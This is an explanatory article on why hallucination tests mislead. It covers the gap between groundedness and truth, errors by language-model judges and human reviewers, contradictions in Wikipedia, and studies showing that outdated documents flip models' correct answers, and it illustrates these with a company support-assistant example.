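# The limits of hallucination tests: wrong reference material, unreliable automatic judges and human calibration

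## What a hallucination test measures

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a fluent answer can contain statements that are false or that appear nowhere in its sources. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, and a hallucination test counts them. The tester asks an AI system a set of questions, compares each answer with a reference text, and reports how often the two fail to match. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe checks of this kind against authoritative medical texts as the dominant way to detect medical hallucinations at scale in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* Increasingly, a second language model does the comparing.

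A hallucination test can aim to measure either *groundedness*, which many papers call faithfulness, or *factual correctness*. A claim is grounded if the reference supports it, and factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the reference contains. Qi, He and Yuan (2024) make the same distinction in *Can We Catch the Elephant?*, between "source faithfulness" and "world factuality". They consider factuality harder to assess, because general knowledge is much harder to collect than one source document.

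People use the word "hallucination" for failures of both groundedness and factual correctness. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but is not hallucinating. Two widely cited surveys that the paper criticises do count errors about the real world as hallucinations. Because usage is unsettled, a *hallucination* is best defined as a claim that fails a stated criterion, either groundedness or factual correctness.

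### From answers to a rate

For example, a company might have a support assistant that answers customers from the company's web pages. The company has cut its product warranty from 24 months to 12 and updated most of its pages, but one still gives 24 months. A customer asks about the warranty and sending a product back. The assistant replies that the warranty lasts 24 months from the date of purchase, return shipping is free and a repair takes about a week.

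The tester first collects perhaps a few hundred answers like this one, to questions similar to those customers ask. The choice of questions limits the result, since the company can learn little about how the assistant handles invoices from a score on warranty questions.

Next, each answer has to be split into claims. A *claim* is one statement that a checker can test separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which many later tests build on, calls these claims atomic facts and uses them because a single sentence often mixes statements that the source supports with statements that it does not. The assistant's remark about the warranty holds two claims, one about its length and one about when it starts. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) sets four conditions for a good split. Each claim should be indivisible, keep its original meaning, be verifiable and make sense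 without the surrounding text. "It starts on the date of purchase" fails the last condition until somebody replaces "it" with "the warranty".

A language model usually splits the answer into claims too, and test designers try to keep it from altering them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word, because a paraphrase can correct the mistake that the test is meant to find. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) shows the model only the answer, so that the reference passages cannot influence the wording of the claims.

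A test checks each claim against a *reference corpus*, which is a set of documents or answer-key entries. When the reference is one short document, the test can give the judge all of it. A large corpus needs a search program, called a retriever, to pick out the passages that seem relevant to each claim. Huang and colleagues retrieve the ten most relevant passages per claim. In the support example, the corpus is the company's web pages, which the assistant also answers from. For the warranty claims, the retriever returns the outdated page.

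Next, a *judge*, which is a language model, gives verdicts on another model's answers, usually under written criteria. Three verdicts are common: support, contradiction and absence. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) labels a claim "entailment" if it follows directly from the reference, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the reference, and "neutral" if the reference is insufficient to settle it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in one of its instructions to the judge. The reference states only that apples are red fruits and that bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is therefore supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, because the reference contains no prices. A fourth label covers sentences that need no source, such as "Enjoy your fruit!" The same instruction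 does not allow the judge to use its own knowledge unless that knowledge is trivial.

For the assistant's answer, a judge that makes no mistakes would return the following.

| Claim | What the fetched pages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts 24 months. | A warranty of 24 months, on the outdated page | Support |
| The warranty starts on the date of purchase. | The same starting date | Support |
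| Return shipping is free. | A rule that the customer pays for return shipping | Contradiction |
| A repair takes about a week. | Nothing about repair times | Absence |

A claim that contradicts the reference pages calls for a different response from one they don't cover. Free shipping conflicts with the company's stated rule, so either the assistant or the page needs correcting. The repair time may well be right, but the pages don't cover it. Some tests ignore this difference. *VeriGraph* (2026) instructs its judge to give a claim 0 whenever the evidence is missing, unrelated, contradictory or too weak, and 1 only when it is sufficient. Huang and colleagues instead add a label, "Ambiguous", for claims on which the retrieved passages disagree. That label would apply here if the retriever had returned both the outdated warranty page and a corrected one.

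The last step turns verdicts into a rate. Min and colleagues define the score of a single answer as a fraction:

score of an answer = (claims that the reference supports) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

A model's score is the average of these fractions over the questions it answered. The warranty answer scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, and its hallucination rate, with groundedness as the criterion, is the other 50%. The formula weights every claim equally, so a wrong repair time lowers the score as much as a wrong warranty period, although a customer might not consider the two errors equally serious.

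Other tests count whole answers. Jacovi and colleagues mark an answer as inaccurate if even one informative claim is ungrounded, so the warranty answer fails. The same four verdicts can therefore make an answer half good or bad, and a published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts claims or answers.

Neither way of counting measures whether an answer is useful. An assistant that replied only "Our products come with a warranty" would score 100%. To prevent this, Jacovi and colleagues also have their judges check whether an answer addresses the user's request at all, and count those that don't as inaccurate.

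### What serves as the reference

In summarisation, the reference is the document that the system summarises. It is fixed, complete and already in the system's input, so a test of groundedness fits the task closely. Hu and colleagues call this the "accurate context" setting because the input contains little irrelevant material.

Their "noisy context" setting covers systems that search a collection and then write an answer from what they find (retrieval-augmented generation), as the support assistant does. The retrieved passages may be off the subject, out of date or at odds with each other, yet the assistant writes its answer from them and the test checks the answer against them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *EvoTrustRAG* that the quality and internal consistency of the retrieved passages carry over to the answer.

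A third kind of test gives the system a question and no documents. The reference is an answer key that the system never sees. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a question set of this kind, with short answers such as a place, a name or a number. For example, the key gives 206 °C as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene and accepts anything from 203 to 206. The judge does not need to split such short answers into claims. It compares each answer with the key and marks it correct, incorrect, not attempted or, if it cannot tell whether the two agree, unknown. A test with an answer key comes closer to measuring factual correctness, provided that the key is right.

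Some tests search the web to check long answers to open questions, which have no source document or answer key. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one such test, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). A language model splits the answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges it by the results, so the reference corpus is whatever the search engine returned that day.

### Why a language model does the judging

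People can do all of this by hand, as they did for the original *FActScore*. Min and colleagues had freelancers check short biographies against Wikipedia, claim by claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They estimated that checking 6,500 more would cost $26,000. A company that wants to retest its assistant after every change would have to pay a similar amount and wait for the results each time.

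Automatic scores existed before language-model judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) names two of the best known, BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference text. They handle free-form answers poorly. "Two years" and "24 months" mean the same but have no word in common, while "24 months" and "12 months" share half their words but give different lengths of time. A language model can recognise that two differently worded statements agree. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it is also fast and cheap enough for large comparisons between systems and for continuous monitoring.

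The convenience of using a language model as a judge has encouraged a good deal of trust in its verdicts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, finds that the method is becoming mainstream and warns that people tend to overtrust it, even when the answers being tested concern safety or fairness and the verdicts need to be extremely reliable.

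### Where the score can go wrong

A page can support a claim that is false. In the example, the judge correctly passed the claim about 24 months because it matched the page, but the customer still has the wrong warranty period. An outdated page can also make a true answer fail. If the assistant had answered "12 months", the judge would have found that this contradicted the page and reported a hallucination. Huang and colleagues note that this whole way of testing assumes that the fetched evidence is factual and relevant enough. The test cannot compensate when that assumption is wrong. Nie and colleagues write that if every passage the search returns contains the same falsehood, the true fact cannot be recovered from them.

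Even when the reference page is correct, the judge may misreport. An *evaluator hallucination* is a judge's statement about the answer, the reference or the task that they do not support. For example, a judge might pass the claim about free return shipping and quote as its reason a free-shipping rule that is on none of the company's pages, or it might fault the assistant for promising 36 months when the answer contained no such promise. Passing the claim about 24 months is not an evaluator hallucination, because the judge accurately reported what the page contains. Judges are language models, and Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan* that the method inherits the judge model's own tendency to hallucinate. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

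Alternatively, people can check the judge. A *human label* is a person's verdict on the same item, under the same criterion as the judge's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes human preference ratings as an important reference for validating automatic evaluators. The tester estimates the judge's errors from a *calibration set*, which consists of items that have both a judge's verdict and a human label. These errors are summarized by the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of truly hallucinated answers that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of sound answers that it passes.

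Both figures assume that the human labels are right, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a test measures groundedness and an answer makes a single claim, that the warranty lasts 24 months. The page supports this claim, so the judge correctly passes the answer. The reviewer happens to know about the cut to 12 months and labels the answer a hallucination. The reviewer is right about the warranty, but the label is wrong because groundedness depends on whether the page supports the claim. The judge now appears to have missed a hallucination, so the estimate of its sensitivity comes out too low. Conversely, a hurried reviewer who accepts the judge's invented free-shipping rule without opening the page makes the judge look better than it is.

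Even a sound calibration set describes the judge only as it was when the labels were made. *Drift* is a change over time in the judge, the tested system, the questions or the corpus that makes an earlier calibration invalid. It can happen without any action by the company. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cautions that language models run on a provider's servers are known to change when the provider updates them, sometimes without notice. Testers therefore keep doing *spot-checks*, human reviews of a sample of items that the automatic pipeline has already scored. The company can also cause drift itself by correcting the warranty page. The reviewer's label of "supported" for the claim about 24 months was accurate when given, but it no longer matches the corrected page.

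## Why an answer can be supported by its sources and still be false

A claim can be grounded and true, grounded but false, true but not grounded, or neither. The four claims in the support assistant's answer cover all four combinations, assuming that the outdated page is wrong only about the length of the warranty and that a repair takes about a week.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The warranty starts on the date of purchase." The page gives this starting date, and it is right. | "The warranty lasts 24 months." The page gives 24 months, but the company has cut the period to 12. |
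| **Not grounded** | "A repair takes about a week." This is right, but no page mentions it. | "Return shipping is free." The page has the customer paying, and that is the rule. |

The claim about the starting date passes both a groundedness test and a test of factual correctness. The claim about the 24 months passes only the groundedness test, and the claim about the repair time passes only the test of factual correctness. The two tests therefore give different results for half the claims in the table.

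*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source document that calls the album "1989" "1988". A system that copies "1988" is faithful to its source but factually wrong. If it corrects the title to "1989", its answer is true, but a groundedness test would penalise it for departing from the source.

### Where the distinction comes from

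*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document, whether or not that part is true. The paper calls true but unsupported content "factual hallucinations". One of its examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for Mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. One system's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, which is a factual hallucination, but also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a name that no Conservative MP had.

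To find out how common such additions were, Maynez and colleagues collected summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, along with the one-sentence introduction a journalist had written for each article. Three trained annotators read all 2,500 texts. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated, as did 76.9% of the journalists' introductions. The systems are long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The journalists' figure is more interesting because they knew more about the stories than the articles contained and included some of it in their introductions. The researchers presumed that these introductions were true and did not check them.

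Annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries and could use Wikipedia and Google Search to do so. For the best system, 26.9% of all summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Most of what these systems added was false, so a lack of support was a good sign of error.

However, the study could not identify claims that were supported by the article but false. Annotators did not check whether faithful summaries were true, and they counted a summary as false if it contradicted the article, so they treated the article as correct. That is reasonable for BBC news, but on the company's web pages the same rules would accept "24 months" and reject "12 months". The paper does contain a hint that a measure of support can be a worse measure of truth. Scores from a program that estimated whether an article entailed its summary had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the annotators'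 verdicts on faithfulness, but only 0.26 with their verdicts on truth.

A year later, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defined support more exactly. It calls a statement *attributable to identified sources* if the system provides passages that back it up. A set of passages *P* backs up a statement *s* at time *t* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the paragraph never gives his age. The time matters because some statements, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", were once false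 and are now true.

If a company shortens its warranty but its page still says 24 months, the sentence "According to the company's page, the warranty lasts 24 months" is true, even though the warranty no longer lasts that long. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately measure this kind of support and avoid absolute judgements of factuality. They hold that assessing factuality requires a further measure, such as one of source quality, alongside theirs. Bang and colleagues caution that the authority behind a judgement of factuality can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

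### Why a better judge would not help

The warranty example shows that a grounded claim can be false. A more general argument shows that no groundedness test can separate the true grounded claims from the false ones, however good its judge is:

1. The verdict depends only on the answer, the reference corpus and the judge.
2. The fact that the answer describes can differ while the answer, the corpus and the judge stay the same.
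3. Therefore the verdict can be the same whether the answer is true or false, and it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Suppose two companies have identical web pages, identical assistants and the same judge. Both assistants tell a customer that the warranty lasts 24 months, as the page says. This is true at one company, but the other cut its warranty last week and has not updated its page. The judge receives exactly the same text from both companies, so it passes both answers, and a more capable judge would too.

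When the instructions restrict the judge to the reference, its verdict depends only on the text it is given. Some judges are partly random and may return different verdicts on the same text, but the chance of each verdict is still the same for both companies. A judge that consults its memory or the web has more material, but that material can be out of date too.

Some answers cannot be false if their sources support them. One kind is a statement about the source itself, such as "The page gives a warranty of 24 months." Many summaries are like this, if readers take them as reports of what an article contains. Some documents also create the facts they describe. If the law holds the company to the terms on its page, the customer does have a 24-month warranty. But most reference texts describe something that exists independently of them, such as a boiling point, a repair time or the date of an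 election, so an answer can match the text and still be false.

### Three objections

People usually base a page on the facts it describes. The company's page gave 24 months because the warranty lasted 24 months at the time. A corpus written this way will support true claims more often than false ones, so support is evidence of truth.

A "supported" verdict is evidence that a claim is true, but it cannot distinguish true supported claims from false ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on the corpus. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, half of them true, and the corpus supports 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It then supports 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so a supported claim is true 90% of the time. If an older corpus supports 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, it supports 450 true claims and 300 false ones, and a supported claim is true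 only 60% of the time. The judge's verdict on each of these claims is "supported" in either case. To find out which kind of corpus they have, testers must check the corpus against the facts, and a groundedness test does not include that step.

A larger corpus would help in two ways, but it would not cure the defect. Fewer true claims would fail merely because no page covers them. The corpus would also be more likely to contain a corrected page alongside the outdated one, so the judge might detect the conflict. But if the two companies each had the same ten thousand pages, the judge would still be unable to tell them apart.

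Adding pages to a corpus can make a test more likely to pass false claims, because the new pages can contain errors. Suppose that each page on a subject has a 2% chance of containing a particular falsehood, independently of the others, and that a test passes a claim if any page supports it. With 10 pages, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 50 pages, it is about 64%. The retriever can add to the problem, since a search for "the warranty lasts 24 months" tends to return pages that mention 24 months. A corpus that contained every relevant truth and no falsehoods would solve these problems, but somebody would have to confirm that it did, which would take the same fact-checking the test was supposed to save.

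A more careful tester might pass a claim only when several sources agree on it. This works very well if the sources make their errors independently. Three pages that are each wrong 10% of the time would then all be wrong only once in a thousand times. But if two of the pages copied the third, all three are wrong whenever the original is, which is 10% of the time. The company's product page, returns page and list of common questions might all take the warranty period from a single database entry. A tester may not be able to see this from the wording of the pages, so counting the pages that agree doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A tester who knows where the pages came from can judge that better, but has to learn it from outside the test.

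### From a groundedness score to a share of true claims

All three objections are right that support can be evidence of truth, and each leaves open how strong the evidence is. A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *g* be the share of claims that are grounded, *a* the share of grounded claims that are true, and *u* the share of the remaining claims that are true. Out of *N* claims, *gN* are grounded, and *a·gN* of these are true. The other (1 − *g*)*N* claims contribute *u*·(1 − *g*)*N* true ones. Adding the true claims and dividing by *N* gives:

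true share = *g·a* + (1 − *g*)·*u*

A groundedness test estimates *g*. It does not estimate *a* or *u*.

An assistant might have a groundedness score of 95% (*g* = 0.95), with half of its ungrounded claims true (*u* = 0.5). If 96% of its grounded claims are true, 1,000 claims include 912 true grounded ones and 25 true ungrounded ones, so 93.7% are true overall. If the reference is worse and only 80% of the grounded claims are true, the counts are 760 and 25, and the true share falls to 78.5%. The share of false claims more than triples, from 6.3% to 21.5%, but the groundedness score is still 95%.

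In the formula, at this score, a change of one percentage point in *a* moves the true share by 0.95 points, while the same change in *u* moves it by only 0.05 points. When the groundedness score is high, a tester with limited time will therefore usually learn more about accuracy by checking whether the reference is right than by investigating the few ungrounded claims.

Comparisons between systems can mislead for the same reason. If *u* stays at 0.5 for both systems, an assistant that scores 98% for groundedness on a corpus with *a* = 0.80 makes true claims 79.4% of the time. An assistant that scores 90% on a corpus with *a* = 0.96 makes true claims 91.4% of the time, despite its lower groundedness score.

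Raising the groundedness score, *g*, makes answers more accurate only if grounded claims are true more often than ungrounded ones (*a* > *u*), because each additional point of *g* changes the true share by *a* − *u* points. If a model has learned facts that are more recent than the company's pages, its ungrounded claims may be true more often than its grounded ones. Training it to stick to the pages would then make its answers less accurate.

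In the formula, *g* is the actual share of grounded claims. A judge's estimate of *g* can be wrong, which adds a separate error to the result.

### When a true claim counts as a hallucination

A groundedness test can pass a false claim, but it can also fail a true one because the reference does not cover it, as with the repair time. This is especially likely when the reference is a short answer key. For instance, in one widely used question set, the key for which city the River Yarra flows through is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The detail about Victoria is true, but the key does not support it.

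Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often judges treat such answers as hallucinations. They begin by writing the two criteria as formulas. Let *R* be the reference and *c* a claim in the answer. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, *R* ⊭ *c* that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts the claim. In slightly simplified notation, an answer is a hallucination:

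- under groundedness, if it contains some claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*;
- under factual correctness, if it contains some claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or for which *c* is specific, verifiable and false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the key is "Paris". Both criteria pass "Paris" and fail "Lyon". Both also fail "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is both unsupported and false. The criteria give different results only when an answer adds something true, like the one about Melbourne. Such an answer fails on groundedness but passes on factual correctness.

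The researchers drew 300 questions from three public question sets and had three small open-weight models answer each one, for 900 answers in total. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness and could consult Wikipedia and other websites when the answer key did not settle a claim. The annotator found hallucinations in 401 answers. The other 499 counted as sound, including vague or evasive answers that asserted nothing false. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

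Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. Under the groundedness instruction, a hallucination was any claim that the reference answer contradicted or did not support, and judges were not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness instruction distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradicted it, and did not count correct additional details as hallucinations. The two most capable judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, differed greatly from each other under the first instruction and much less under the second. The counts below are totals across the three answering models.

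| Judge | Instruction | Answers flagged, of 900 | Sound answers flagged, of 499 | Hallucinated answers missed, of 401 | Agreement with the human labels (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Groundedness | 778 | 381 | 4 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 430 | 76 | 47 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Groundedness | 442 | 84 | 43 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 397 | 54 | 58 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

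The last column gives the range of *Cohen's kappa* (κ) across the three answering models. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lowest κ in the table is 0.02, for the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. Under the groundedness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of them, while the human annotator found 153 hallucinations. GPT-5.4 and the annotator agreed on 52% of the answers, but a judge that flagged that many at random would agree on about 51%. The two human annotators reached a κ of 0.81 on the answers they both labelled.

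A one-word key supports very little, so GPT-5.4 may have followed the groundedness instruction to the letter and is not necessarily a bad judge. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instruction more leniently, but Valjakka and colleagues do not explain why. They also collected no human labels for groundedness, so their data cannot show which judge applied the instruction better. The comparison does show that a tester who wants factual correctness but writes an instruction about support can get a hallucination rate of 86% from one judge and 49% from another, when the human figure is 45%.

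Correcting the criterion raised agreement in 19 of the 21 pairs of judge and answering model. Both exceptions involved Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge under the corrected instruction. Even with that instruction, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's real answers, although it had passed six simple cases written to check that judges understood the rule.

The factual-correctness instruction was also longer than the groundedness instruction and included a decision tree, which alone might have helped the judges. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each instruction and tested all four with GPT-5-mini. With the groundedness criterion, κ was 0.41 for the short version and 0.31 for the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 with the factual-correctness criterion. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from changing the criterion.

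Another experiment tested whether the judges flagged answers because of true additions. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and used a language model to delete everything except the core answer. A human check removed two failed deletions, leaving 138 pairs, in which the average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. Under the groundedness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers and 32 of the shortened ones. Additions therefore explain more than half, but not all, of these false alarms.

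Older automatic methods were also biased on the same data. A program trained to detect entailment wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, mostly erred in the other direction and missed 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers. Valjakka and colleagues list several studies of hallucination detectors that took their labels from word overlap with an answer key, so a detector's score in these studies partly reflects how well it agrees with word overlap.

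The formula also works with their counts if whole answers replace claims, "sound" replaces "true", and *g* is the share of answers that GPT-5.4 passed under the groundedness instruction. GPT-5.4 passed 122 of the 900 answers, so *g* is 0.14. Of those 122, 118 were sound, so *a* is 0.97. Of the 778 answers it flagged, 381 were sound, so *u* is 0.49. The formula gives a sound share of 55%, against a groundedness score of 14%. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, the corresponding *u* for the best system was only about 0.11, although they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. Testers therefore have to measure *u* on their own material.

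It is uncertain how far the results extend. Valjakka and colleagues tested only English questions with short answer keys, and the answers came from three relatively small models. The main comparisons rest on one annotator's labels, which the researchers acknowledge are not free of error, and yes-or-no labels don't measure how serious an error is. Agreement was also lower on the 258 answers that were cut off by a length limit. For GPT-5.4 with the corrected instruction, κ was 0.56 on these answers and 0.79 on complete ones.

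Researchers also disagree about when a true but unsupported statement should count against a system. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to open questions and accept that groundedness may be the right target for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions even in summaries, if they improve the summary. The right standard depends largely on what readers need the source for. Background knowledge can improve a news summary. But if the support assistant promises a repair within a week and no page backs this up, the company has made a promise that nobody approved, even if it turns out to be accurate.

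Changing the criterion also does not fix the problem of a wrong reference. The formula for factual correctness still counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, and the annotators checked other sources only when the reference could not settle a claim. If the reference wrongly gave a 12-month warranty as 24 months, an assistant that answered "12 months" would fail under both criteria.

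## How often reference material is wrong

The share of supported claims that are true, *a* in the formula above, depends largely on how often the reference is wrong and in what way. The table lists six kinds of failure and illustrates most of them with examples from the company's web pages.

| Failure | Example | Can a groundedness test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Somebody typed 42 months instead of 24. | No. A claim of 42 months matches the page. |
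| Contradiction | The product page gives 24 months and the returns page gives 12. | Only if the retriever returns both pages and the judge can report a conflict. |
| Outdated statement | The page gives 24 months, which was right until the company cut the warranty. | Only if the retrieved text shows its age and the judge takes that into account. |
| Retracted or satirical source | A medical journal has withdrawn a paper, or a joke article reads like advice. | Only if the retrieved text carries the retraction notice or is recognisably a joke. |
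| Correct passage about the wrong entity | The page describes the warranty of another product with a similar name. | Yes, if the passage has enough detail to tell the two apart. |
| Wrong answer in an answer key | The key gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical. | Only indirectly, when many good systems fail the same question. |

A passage about the wrong entity is easy to overlook because everything in it may be true. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning says his half-brother Jonathan was born in 1859. The article on their father, also called Jonathan Browning, gives 1805 as the father's birth year. A judge that checks the son's birth year against the father's article may report a contradiction where there is none. Retrievers also return many useless pages. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that took the top ten Google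 results for each question in two public question sets. Pages completely irrelevant to the answer made up 34% of the results for one set and 50% for the other. Only some of those pages would have been about a namesake.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Many hallucination tests use Wikipedia as their reference. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. The paper counts a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the corpus contradicts it. Checking for this takes more work than ordinary fact-checking, which can stop at the first passage that supports the claim.

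The researchers drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. They then ran a program called CLAIRE on each one. In CLAIRE, a language model searches Wikipedia repeatedly for conflicting passages, looks up ambiguous names and technical terms, and gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 facts. People checked these and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

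3.3% ± 2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 ÷ 700) = 3.3% ± 1.7%, or 1.6% to 5.0%

Across the whole encyclopedia, that would be between 37.6 and 121.9 million facts.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions, and nobody checked the 656 facts it did not flag. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so the actual rate could be above 5%.

The contradictions carry over into test sets built on Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. The same method found that other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% (± 0.5) of the claims labelled as supported. One of these concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title to 1492, so a judge that received the table instead of the right article would refute the claim.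 In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have one answer each, 4.0% (± 1.1) of the examples conflict with other Wikipedia content.

The researchers also built a larger collection, WikiCollide, with 331 inconsistent facts. More than half (54.7%) involve numbers, and 23.0% are off by exactly one, often in a year. Others take arithmetic to notice. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gives his birth date as February 1902, so he turned 34 that year. These proportions do not describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the collection draws on its most important articles and on facts that a program had flagged as suspicious.

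A corpus's contradiction rate can be higher or lower than its error rate. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be true, so some of the 23 confirmed facts could be correct. A false statement that appears only once, or that every page repeats, contradicts nothing in the corpus. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 facts, 40 of them false, and 10 of the false ones each conflict with one true fact. That makes 20 facts inconsistent, so the contradiction rate is 2% while the error rate is 4%. If another corpus of the same size has 10 false facts that each conflict with three true ones, its contradiction rate is 4% and its error rate is 1%. Some conflicts involve no error. In WikiCollide, 10.6% of conflicts come from different definitions or interpretations of a term.

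The Wikipedia study therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of false facts, but it does show that for at least a few claims in every hundred, the verdict can depend on which page the retriever returns. The same rate may not apply to a company's help pages, because Wikipedia has many thousands of readers who can correct it, while help pages usually have a handful.

### Outdated documents

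An outdated page can mislead the judge, and it can also make the assistant give up a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often this second problem happens. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. One of the legal reversals came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had for four decades required courts to defer to federal agencies.

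Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and one document supporting each answer. The researchers first asked a model the question without any document. If the answer was right, they asked again with the outdated document and checked whether the answer was still right. The flip rate is therefore:

flip rate = (answers that became wrong with the outdated document) ÷ (answers that were right without it)

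The rate excludes questions that the model got wrong from the start, so it measures only the harm done by the document. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the final human labels on 185 of 200. The table shows results for a prompt that told the tested model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
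| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

These four models are fairly old, but outdated documents can mislead newer ones too. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field without help, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law.

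The results are more telling when the prompt doesn't instruct the model to follow the document, because a model that follows it when told to is arguably just obeying. On medical questions, a document introduced only by its year overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. Companies often want an assistant to answer only from their pages, which is similar to giving it this instruction.

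Ahmed and colleagues then replaced the outdated documents with current ones for the same 87 medical questions and six open-weight models. No correct answer became wrong, and between 97% and 100% of the answers that had been wrong became correct. The models could therefore use a document, but they had trouble deciding when to disregard one.

A groundedness test gives no credit for that decision. Dai and colleagues distinguish four situations, based on whether the model's own knowledge is right and whether the retrieved text is right. If only the text is wrong, they want the system to rely on what it knows, and if neither is credible, to decline to answer. The flip rates are direct evidence for the possibility that training a model to stick to the retrieved text can make its answers less accurate.

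Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a working system. Each "document" was a single sentence made from a template, with a year and a recommendation. A real page has more context, which might reveal its age or make it more persuasive. The researchers also chose every question because the guidance had changed, so the rates only describe what happens once an outdated page reaches the model. A company would still need to find out how often its own retriever returns one.

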